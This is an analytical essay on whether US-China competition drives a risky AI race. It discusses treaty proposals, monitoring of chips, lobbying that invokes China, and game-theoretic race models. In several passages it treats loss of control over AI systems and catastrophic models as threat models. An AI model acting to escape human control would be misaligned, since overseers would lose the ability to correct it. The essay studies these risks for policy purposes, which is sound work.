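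Friedman argues that a shared danger does not determine who gains from an agreement. The concessions that would attract China are the ones most likely to make the United States refuse, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. He also thinks Plan A rests on a misunderstanding of state capacity, which he regards as specific to particular tasks. China is good at directing firms and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger legal institutions but much less power to direct its companies quickly. He says Plan A works only if each country suddenly acquires the other's strengths.

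This is a serious problem for anyone who infers China's value as a treaty partner directly from its building record. Supporters can reply that a treaty needs China to open only certain sites to inspectors, not its political system, and Barnett notes that the Soviet Union did as much under the START treaties. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed laws to make American companies comply with the conventions on chemical weapons and on ozone-depleting substances. So for a narrow purpose, both countries could probably develop the abilities they lack. It is much less certain that they could do so in three years, let alone in the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for registering chips.

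Plan A also leaves open what the two governments would do once monitoring was in place. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the plan's openness about how companies train AI but objects that it contains no procedure for making decisions. The post also warns that either country could easily cripple the other's economy by destroying its compute. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' supply, for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

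In the interview, the team behind Plan A put the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman reports individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent, and a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks much less of governments. The US government could impose his common rules on American companies and agree safety standards with its allies before there was a system for inspecting Chinese data centres, although Chinese developers could carry on in the meantime.

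### Why supporters want to start early

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still act on the danger if they became convinced of it later. He describes four kinds of development that could prevent them from doing so.

| Development | Examples | How reversible, according to Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Chips spread too widely to trace; operators get round the monitoring | Spread: difficult. Evasion of monitoring: reversible |
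| Weaker training limits | Developers train across many small sites; better methods need less compute | Training across sites: difficult. Better methods: almost impossible |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | A company trains one, releases it, or loses control of it | Almost impossible |
| Loss of political feasibility | Society depends on AI; companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; the two powers go to war | Company influence and refusals: reversible. Dependence and geopolitical change: difficult |

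The third row matters most for timing. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small group of chips can run it afterwards. Before training, a government has to watch a limited number of large data centres, but afterwards it may have to watch every small group of chips that could run the model. Nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could do much of the work of AI research, because it could help to build something worse.

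Better training methods make the same job harder every year. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 100 times more compute than a treaty allows, and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor of r each year. The limit would then stop working after t years, where:

rᵗ = 100, so t = log 100 ÷ log r

Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The limit would last a little over four years if r is 3 and a little over one year if r is 60. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips. It also means that a government can lose the ability to enforce a limit even if its administrative capacity stays the same.

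Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return beforehand, so he recommends acting early. That makes his argument hard to test, since someone could have made it in any recent year and could make it again next year. However, some of his premises are changing. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AI was not obviously able to speed up AI research by much. A year later, Barnett listed the companies' efforts to automate that research among the trends reducing the time left to act. The measures he recommends for now are also modest. He asks governments to track chips, require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities, fund research on monitoring, and exchange information with China.

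Barnett would also use export controls to keep chipmaking equipment in few countries. Anthropic wants such controls to preserve an American lead, while Barnett wants them so that inspectors will have fewer factories to watch. China may care little about the difference. If the controls speed up its drive for self-sufficiency, as Jensen Huang argues, they could cause the spread of chipmaking equipment that Barnett wants to prevent.

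### What Chinese officials have said

An agreement also needs a willing partner. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scholars as evidence that China might be one. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. In 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

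These statements show that loss of control is an acceptable subject at the top of the Chinese government, so American negotiators would not have to introduce it. But none of the officials promises to cap AI development. The most alarming remarks come from scholars. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, has warned of human extinction and signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. He and two other prominent scientists help lead China's AI safety institute, through which they can convey their views to the government, but those views are not policy.

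MIRI chose the statements to encourage cooperation, and a country that is behind gives up very little by talking about restraint. Orders that slowed China's own laboratories would be better evidence. The officials also repeatedly say they want rules made within the United Nations, with all countries taking part, whereas MIRI's draft gives the decisions to two governments. Beijing might well enjoy that status, but it would have to explain the arrangement to the developing countries whose interests it claims to defend.

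### Whether the power to enforce is also the power to defect

A government that can make its laboratories obey a treaty can also order them to break it in secret. Dodge and Hochberg expect this from the Communist Party. Supporters answer that a secret programme would still need chips and people, which outsiders can look for. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for one without anyone noticing their absence. This answer depends on how well foreign intelligence and inspectors work, and it would be much weaker if AI systems could replace the researchers.

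The design of an agreement also affects how much a party could gain by cheating. In his interview, Kokotajlo argues that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects that Plan A permits. MIRI's draft would halt progress in legal AI, so even a slow secret project would eventually overtake everyone. Plan A therefore weakens the motive to cheat, but it does so by letting all sides build very powerful systems. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan.

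A state could also break the agreement openly by taking over its own monitored data centres. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than three hours and reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days, so the other side would have to detect the breach, decide what to do and act within days or weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, so they chose to keep the chips under guard. Strong administrative capacity does not help much here, because the inspectors may know what is happening and be unable to stop it.

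### The risk of concentrating power at home

Enforcing such a treaty would give governments considerable power over their citizens. Governments would decide who may train larger models, which research people may publish, and where some scientists may work. For the most serious breaches, Scher and colleagues point to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for sharing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. They list extreme concentration of power among the dangers of advanced AI, but their draft would concentrate some power in governments to prevent a danger they consider worse.

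Most people would barely notice the chip rules, because gaming computers and small businesses fall well below a threshold of 16 H100s. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A on similar grounds. But it concedes that if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might have to ration the chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that they could not train AI. Limits on research delay the need for such measures by stopping the dangerous amount of compute from shrinking towards what an ordinary household owns. These limits would protect the public's privacy, but a few thousand researchers would lose much of their own.

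In Mann's terms, the rules on chips require infrastructural power, which democracies already use to collect taxes and inspect nuclear plants. Monitoring scientists and banning publications come closer to despotic power, which courts and Congress would need to limit in the United States. China has no independent courts to do this. Friedman worries that AI will further concentrate power in the party-state even without a treaty, and a treaty would give the party a respectable reason to watch its scientists more closely. Those scientists include the people who would have to report a secret Chinese project, and closer surveillance would make them less likely to do so.

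## The case that the race has other causes than the rival's strength

Most of the people who want to stay ahead of China or make a treaty with it think China's strength is what makes the United States hurry. A third group doubts this and says that China is not trying to win the race Americans accuse it of running. In its view, investors, Washington politics and competition between companies drive the American pace, with China as the justification.

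### Whether China is in the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, set out this view in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and a review of expert positions, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), quotes the main steps of his argument. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the idea that AI will bring one country global dominance circulates almost only in the West and does not match how people in China describe AI. He concludes that the race began as a fiction and largely remains one. He objects to the fiction because it justifies progress at all costs, including policies that favour AI companies, and because it could bring about the race it describes.

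This argument depends on what China wants rather than what it can build. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and were more interested in getting the economy to use AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China was running several different AI races, including one for more efficient models. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

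China builds fast enough that it could enter the race late, so an American who fears China can accept all of this and still want a head start. The best reply is that a late entry would be detectable, and the United States could watch for it without racing in the meantime. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), a serious state project to build AGI would require Beijing to bring the country's compute under central control, and Beijing had made no concerted move to do so.

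China's lack of interest in superintelligence could hinder a treaty as well as help it. Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different beliefs about what the weapons could destroy. A government that considers superintelligence a fantasy has little fear of it, and so little reason to accept inspections meant to prevent it.

### What drives the American companies

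Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is among American companies. In 2025 those companies were together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in trying to build it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage says the corner-cutting he fears is already visible among companies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports from 2023 and 2024 that leading companies fell short of commitments to invest in safety, suppressed whistleblowers and rushed out products. The reports of rushed releases go back to 2023, before the Chinese models that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe as matching Western ones, so competition among Western companies is the more likely cause of the early haste.

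Some people who warned about China also profited from the response. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the American government in 2017 by warning intelligence officials about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, has told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. It now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would all gain from the build-out he called for.

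These cases show who gained from the fear of China, but people can profit from a warning that is true. Transformer grants that some of the people giving this warning are sincere. Rendall and colleagues compare it more carefully with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The usual example is the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s. AI companies know more than Congress about their own models, but they have no similar advantage in judging Beijing's intentions, so officials could check claims about those intentions elsewhere.

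### China as an argument against regulation

American companies have used China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, after the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer gives these examples:

| Who | What they wanted | How they used China |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Senate testimony, 2018 | No restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition | Americans would "fall behind Chinese competitors" |
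| A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests before the release of powerful models | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, 2025 | No patchwork of state AI laws | Slower innovation would let China surge ahead |
| OpenAI, comments on the federal AI Action Plan, 2025 | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | More than 30 mentions, with China in every proposal |

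The argument seems to have worked in Congress. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that technology lobbyists had apparently reversed a push for regulation by saying that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. In the following months, senior legislators from both parties opposed prominent safety proposals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same language on all sides at a Senate hearing in May 2025. The Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". Lawfare reports that when Congress considered stopping the states from regulating AI, one lobbyist argued that separate state laws would slow the country in its race with China.

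This record shows that the argument is popular, but not how many votes it changed. Legislators may have opposed the bills for other reasons and mentioned China because that reason sounded better. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

People also use fear of China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports because it sees China as a dangerous competitor. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both start from China's strength, so something else must explain their disagreement. Commercial interest is an obvious possible explanation, although people who agree about a threat often sincerely disagree about the remedy.

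### The cost of trying to hold China back

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), an essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, puts much of the blame for the race on the idea of controlling compute. AI safety researchers first proposed such control to prevent misuse by anyone. In 2021 and 2022, think tanks and officials increasingly applied the idea to China, believing that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

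Triolo disputes that these controls can keep China behind. DeepSeek built advanced models in spite of them, and Huawei is rebuilding the chip supply chain inside China. He estimates that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, though he does not explain how he got the figure. China also retaliated by restricting critical minerals. Worse, in his view, the controls block an international safety system, which cannot work without China. And if Beijing believed that American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have.

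Triolo and Ó hÉigeartaigh reach similar conclusions from different premises. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that China is not trying to win, while Triolo says that it is too capable to be held back. Triolo's argument will not reassure anyone who fears a strong China, though it suggests that chip controls are a poor answer to that fear. One of his remedies is for companies to publish their model weights, so that each country can see how close the other is to AGI. But once anyone can download a dangerous model, a treaty can no longer control who runs it.

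### Why fear of a strong rival may not justify racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence would be a mistake even if China is strong and is trying to build it. The argument starts from two assumptions borrowed from people who want to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. For the advantage to be decisive, it would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

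On these assumptions, an American project would give China a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to escape this danger, and none of them helps:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would do. In that case China is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely, because its energy use, supply chain and researchers would give it away.
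- China might expect to win. The race would then be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can steal the research and has more reason to use force if they cannot.

Winning the race would also be dangerous. A system able to defeat any army would threaten the country that built it if people lost control of it, and a sudden jump in ability would leave little time to develop controls. Even a controlled system would give a company or a few officials decisive power over everyone else in the United States, which could end the democracy that Americans had raced to protect.

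Katzke and Futerman therefore model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability, in one country's judgement, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice if:

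10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), so p > 1/9

About 11 per cent confidence would be enough, but the numbers are only illustrations, and the result depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. If that gain were 9 instead of 2, the country would need more than 50 per cent confidence. Above 10, it would race whatever it expected the other to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of an American lead think the gain is large because they expect the United States to stay in control of what it builds, and the model cannot settle whether they are right.

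Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational government does race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It builds one anyway because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will do so if America does not, which it considers just as bad. To change that decision, verification would have to bring the American estimate of the Chinese risk below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful, since Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking one requires access to the other's secrets.

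The argument also applies only to a race for decisive power. Katzke and Futerman say that most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

### Being first and spreading the technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a different reason to worry less about who invents a technology first. *Engines of power* (2023), which he wrote with Allan Dafoe, compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry. In Katzke and Futerman's summary of the argument, such a technology spreads gradually through economies and across borders. A country gains power by using it widely and can remain competitive without being at the frontier.

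If AI follows this pattern, a Chinese laboratory that announced the best model in the world would not suddenly put the United States at China's mercy. American companies could copy or match the model while factories, hospitals and armies in both countries were still learning to use the previous one. An article from the Lowy Institute makes the same point about an American breakthrough. It predicts that Chinese laboratories would follow closely, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

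A country would then lose less from a pause in frontier training than supporters of a lead believe, since companies could continue to spread existing models through the economy. But Ding's argument still leaves some reason to fear a capable state, because it shifts attention from inventing AI to adopting it, and China's government has made adoption the centre of its AI policy. Anthropic's warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster fits this reasoning.

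It is unclear whether China is ahead in adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a July 2024 survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones, but says that other surveys and criteria give contradictory results. A government can order ministries to use AI and subsidise it for companies, but it is harder to make either more productive with it. China's record of building railways is therefore better evidence of its ability to build data centres than of its ability to adopt AI.

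Ding's argument that being first brings little holds if AI progresses gradually. It would fail if AI started to improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up, but Katzke and Futerman argue that in that case trying to be first invites war and loss of control. The best reply for those who want to race is that progress will fall between these two cases. A lead of a year might then allow one country to find weaknesses in the other's computer networks and repair its own, which would be valuable but not decisive. That would justify some effort to stay ahead, but not the claim that losing means "game over".

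### If both causes are at work

A race that began as talk can become real. The first line of the American AI Action Plan says that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that this line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Baker and colleagues think that lawmakers in both countries have backed away from stricter proposals because neither government wants to fall behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that Chinese AI leaders had been warned not to travel to the United States. These are weak signs of a race to superintelligence, since the money could be for adoption and the warnings could be ordinary caution. But once each government expects the other to race, it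 no longer matters much who first called it a race. A change of language in Washington would not be enough to end it, and each side would want evidence of what the other was doing.

Competition between countries may also drive the race, even if competition between companies does too, and the events of September 2026 offer a rough test. Dario Amodei wanted common rules for American frontier companies, which would have eased the commercial pressure on each of them. If that pressure were the whole explanation, the government should have had little reason to refuse, yet Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson both responded by pointing to the contest with China. Fear of China, or at least its political appeal, therefore worked against restraint even when a leading company was asking for it. The test is imperfect because other companies and investors opposed such rules, and politicians may cite China when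 they have other motives.

Some critics of the race story accept that the rivalry is real. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur who has written with Triolo, calls the competition and its risks genuine but thinks Washington has built its strategy on an incomplete understanding of them. This moderate view fits the evidence better than the claim that China is only an excuse. Commercial rivalry probably explains most of the American laboratories' speed, and fear of China helps explain why the government does not slow them down.

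If so, the United States could reduce much of the pressure to race on its own by setting common rules for its companies. It would need China's cooperation mainly to make a longer or stricter limit safe. The main obstacle would be domestic opposition. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. According to Transformer, the fund opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and its backers could easily describe a treaty that way.

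## Does a stronger rival lead to racing? Formal models and arms-race history

Even if American companies started the race, China's strength could affect how much risk the two countries take. Supporters of an American lead think a close rival forces the leader to hurry, while supporters of a treaty think it gives the leader a reason to negotiate. Both can happen in formal models of such races, depending on the gap between the rivals, how much a small lead matters, how badly each side wants to avoid losing to the other, and what each knows about the other.

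### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how the security dilemma can set countries against each other even when none of them wants to attack. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a navy strong enough to protect Britain's trade could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended.

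Jervis compared the problem with two games, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, which has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust alone is not enough to prevent cheating. Jervis thought inspection could help states willing to cooperate as long as the other side did, by warning them of danger. Dividing a large bargain into small steps would also help, since neither side could then gain or lose much from a single betrayal.

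He considered the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, while a more vulnerable one has to act at the first sign of danger. Americans disagreed about how vulnerable they were when deciding whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe "all but certain". Scott Bessent's remark that losing in AI would mean "game over" is similar to the supporters' view, and James Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI is similar to the opponents'.

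The dilemma also depends on the technology. According to Jervis, it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, because a cautious state then has to arm just as an aggressor would. Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart, so Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose rules would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. That might ease a race in weapons, but it would do less about a race to superintelligence, where a system built for civilian use could be just as dangerous.

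Governments can also make a dilemma look worse than it is by overlooking an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concludes that Britain should build. It omits the case in which neither does. The four-step argument for an American lead, by contrast, includes mutual restraint as an option but rejects it.

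### An invented example

A small game with invented numbers shows where a rival's strength comes in. Two countries each choose between restraint and racing. Winning the race is worth 10, losing it −10, and mutual restraint 4 to each. A catastrophe is worth −40 to both, whoever is ahead. Its probability is 10 per cent if one country races and 20 per cent if both do. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it can expect:

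0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5

That is slightly better than the 4 it would get from mutual restraint, so each country is tempted to race. Now suppose that the leader is already racing. If its rival holds back, the rival gets:

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−40) = −13

If the rival races too, and has a probability w of winning, it gets:

0.8 × [10w − 10(1 − w)] + 0.2 × (−40) = 16w − 16

Racing is the better reply only if 16w − 16 is greater than −13, which means that w must be above 3/16, or about 0.19. A weaker rival does better to stand down. The leader's position changes with the rival's strength as follows:

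| Rival's chance of winning if both race | Rival's best reply | Chance of catastrophe | Leader's payoff from racing | Leader's gain from a deal instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Race | 20% | −8 | 12 |
| 30% | Race | 20% | −4.8 | 8.8 |
| 20% | Race | 20% | −3.2 | 7.2 |
| 15% | Stand down | 10% | 5 | None (a loss of 1) |

People who want a commanding American lead can find support in the last row. When the rival is too weak to compete, the danger is half what it is with an equal rival, and the leader gets its best result. But the leader still races and has no reason to accept a limit. With an equal rival, a deal is worth 12 to the leader. A stronger rival therefore makes the race more dangerous and an agreement more valuable. The agreement still isn't safe, because with these numbers each country would gain a little by breaking its promise while the other kept to it.

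The game changes if racing is more dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent with one country racing and 30 per cent with two. Racing alone is then worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0

Neither country now wants to race if it expects the other to hold back. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a Stag Hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. If two equal rivals both race, each gets −12, which is terrible but better than the −16 a country gets by holding back while the other races. Each does better by holding back only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the other will too.

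In this second version, mutual restraint is much easier when the rival is weak. If the rival's chance of winning is below about 21 per cent, it does better by holding back, whatever the leader does. A leader that knows this can safely hold back too. A large lead could therefore help the leader to stop, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hope, when both sides consider racing very dangerous, but it removes the leader's reason to stop when they consider racing only moderately dangerous.

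### Why a close race can be dangerous

In the invented game, a country either races or does not. Real developers can also choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

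Suppose that both teams know the gap between their capabilities, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning like that is worth about s − Δ to it, because the AI would probably fail in all other cases. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as:

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), so s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader can be exactly that careful and no more. At full enmity, a gap of 0.8 leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.2 leaves 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, a leader with the larger gap can be completely safe, while one with the smaller gap runs a 60 per cent risk. In this model, a stronger rival does lead to racing, and hostility makes the effect worse.

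The result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. A team that is barely ahead would lose the race by taking slightly more care, so it takes almost none. Research is rarely that predictable, because a weaker laboratory sometimes has the right idea first. A leading team that knows luck plays a large part has less to gain from taking less care.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams at full enmity with capabilities between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give a 42 per cent chance of disaster if both teams' capabilities are public, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, two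 strong teams also take large risks if they are closely matched.

### How much a small lead decides

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but let luck affect the result. A country's performance is still its capability minus its safety. Its chance of winning now depends on its lead in performance and on a number, m, for how decisive the race is:

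chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

With a lead of 0.1, a country wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10, and over 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model reduces to the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

A more decisive race, in which a small lead matters more, is usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. They compete less when they can see that the gap between them is wide, but cut corners when they can see that it is narrow. In the main numerical example, this knowledge makes the race safer overall when decisiveness, m, is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Sarah Kreps's case for an open race, which would let each side see what the other can do, is therefore sounder if small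 leads do little to decide the winner.

When capabilities are secret, a country cannot respond to the real gap and has to act on what it knows of its own capability. Strong countries take more care because they will probably win anyway, while countries that think they are behind take less. A capable rival that hides its progress could therefore cause a race even if the two countries were far apart, because the other country might assume it was behind.

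Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness changed during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say how much an extra laboratory would help. Scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American planners to forecast when a bomb would be ready. Spending rose to 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, and in 1945 the project held its first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. AI may be going through a similar change, since companies can now predict fairly well how much they will gain from more chips. If so, the race is entering the range where a narrow gap is most dangerous.

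Two of the model's extensions bear on the United States and China. In the basic version, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. In the first extension, the loser's tests can cause one too, and both countries become less careful because each one's precautions protect it less. AI probably fits this extension better than the basic version, since a company could lose control of a model without being in first place. In the second extension, dictatorships mind a disaster less than democracies do, and a democracy competing with a dictatorship becomes less careful in response. This lower concern is an assumption based on how states behave in wars, so it isn't evidence of how the Chinese government regards AI accidents.

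### Why a rival that is behind can be more dangerous

A country can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which two countries can do this. Each country has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in each round. In every round it decides whether to deploy the technology, and in which version. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of causing a disaster. A weaker version that it understands better is safer. A country at the third level knows enough to deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which again measures enmity and is always less than 1.

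*Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that the effect of a gap on the danger depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If they are moderately hostile, or if the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard takes the risk of deploying it while still behind. The danger then falls when the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The outcome depends roughly on hostility multiplied by how well the laggard's technology works. When that product is very low, nobody deploys anything before it is safe.

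Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level hope to win honestly, and those hopelessly behind give up, but one who is slightly behind might win by cutting across the grass. A technology leader may also respond to such a rival by taking more risk, to finish before the rival causes a disaster that would hurt both.

This conflicts with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a wider gap is always safer. The results differ because the races end differently. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a country that is behind keeps some chance of winning in every round, however well the leader is doing, and both countries can expect a safe version of the technology if they wait. Stafford and colleagues suspect that if a laggard could fall far enough behind to give up, the danger would peak just before it did. If they are right, Washington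 could face more danger while extending a lead from six months to the 24 months Anthropic hopes for than it would with either lead.

In this model, as in the invented game, danger can lead countries to hold back. In a numerical example with low enmity, both countries always deploy the strongest version they have when each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back while it is behind. Above 20 per cent, the leader can hold back as well. Making a dangerous technology slightly safer can therefore raise the total risk, because countries become more willing to use it. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is harmful. When enmity is high, countries are more likely to deploy anyway, so making the technology safer lowers the total risk.

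### When a leader has a reason to bargain

None of these models includes a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a draft, adds one. In each round of its game, two countries decide whether to do AI research, which brings ordinary benefits and might suddenly produce a transformative system. Research also causes occasional failures that harm both countries. The leader can offer to share some of what it has learned if the laggard stops its own research, and either side can go back to racing if the other breaks the deal.

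The laggard accepts a deal if it is far enough behind, because it will probably lose the race anyway and would rather have the technology. The leader offers one only if it has something to fear from the laggard. When the rewards of coming first are high, *The IAEA Solution* finds that rivals may be able to avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one numerical example, the laggard refuses when it is one discovery behind, both sides agree when the gap is two, and the leader refuses when the gap is three or more.

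The Goldilocks effect does not always hold. If ordinary AI brings only small benefits, a country that is far behind will give up even without a deal, so a large lead is enough to prevent a race. The effect requires a laggard that would continue its research however far behind it was, because the ordinary benefits are worth having. China fits that description well, since its government wants AI mainly for the economy. This makes China less likely to drop out if the American lead grows, and the United States more likely to lose interest in bargaining.

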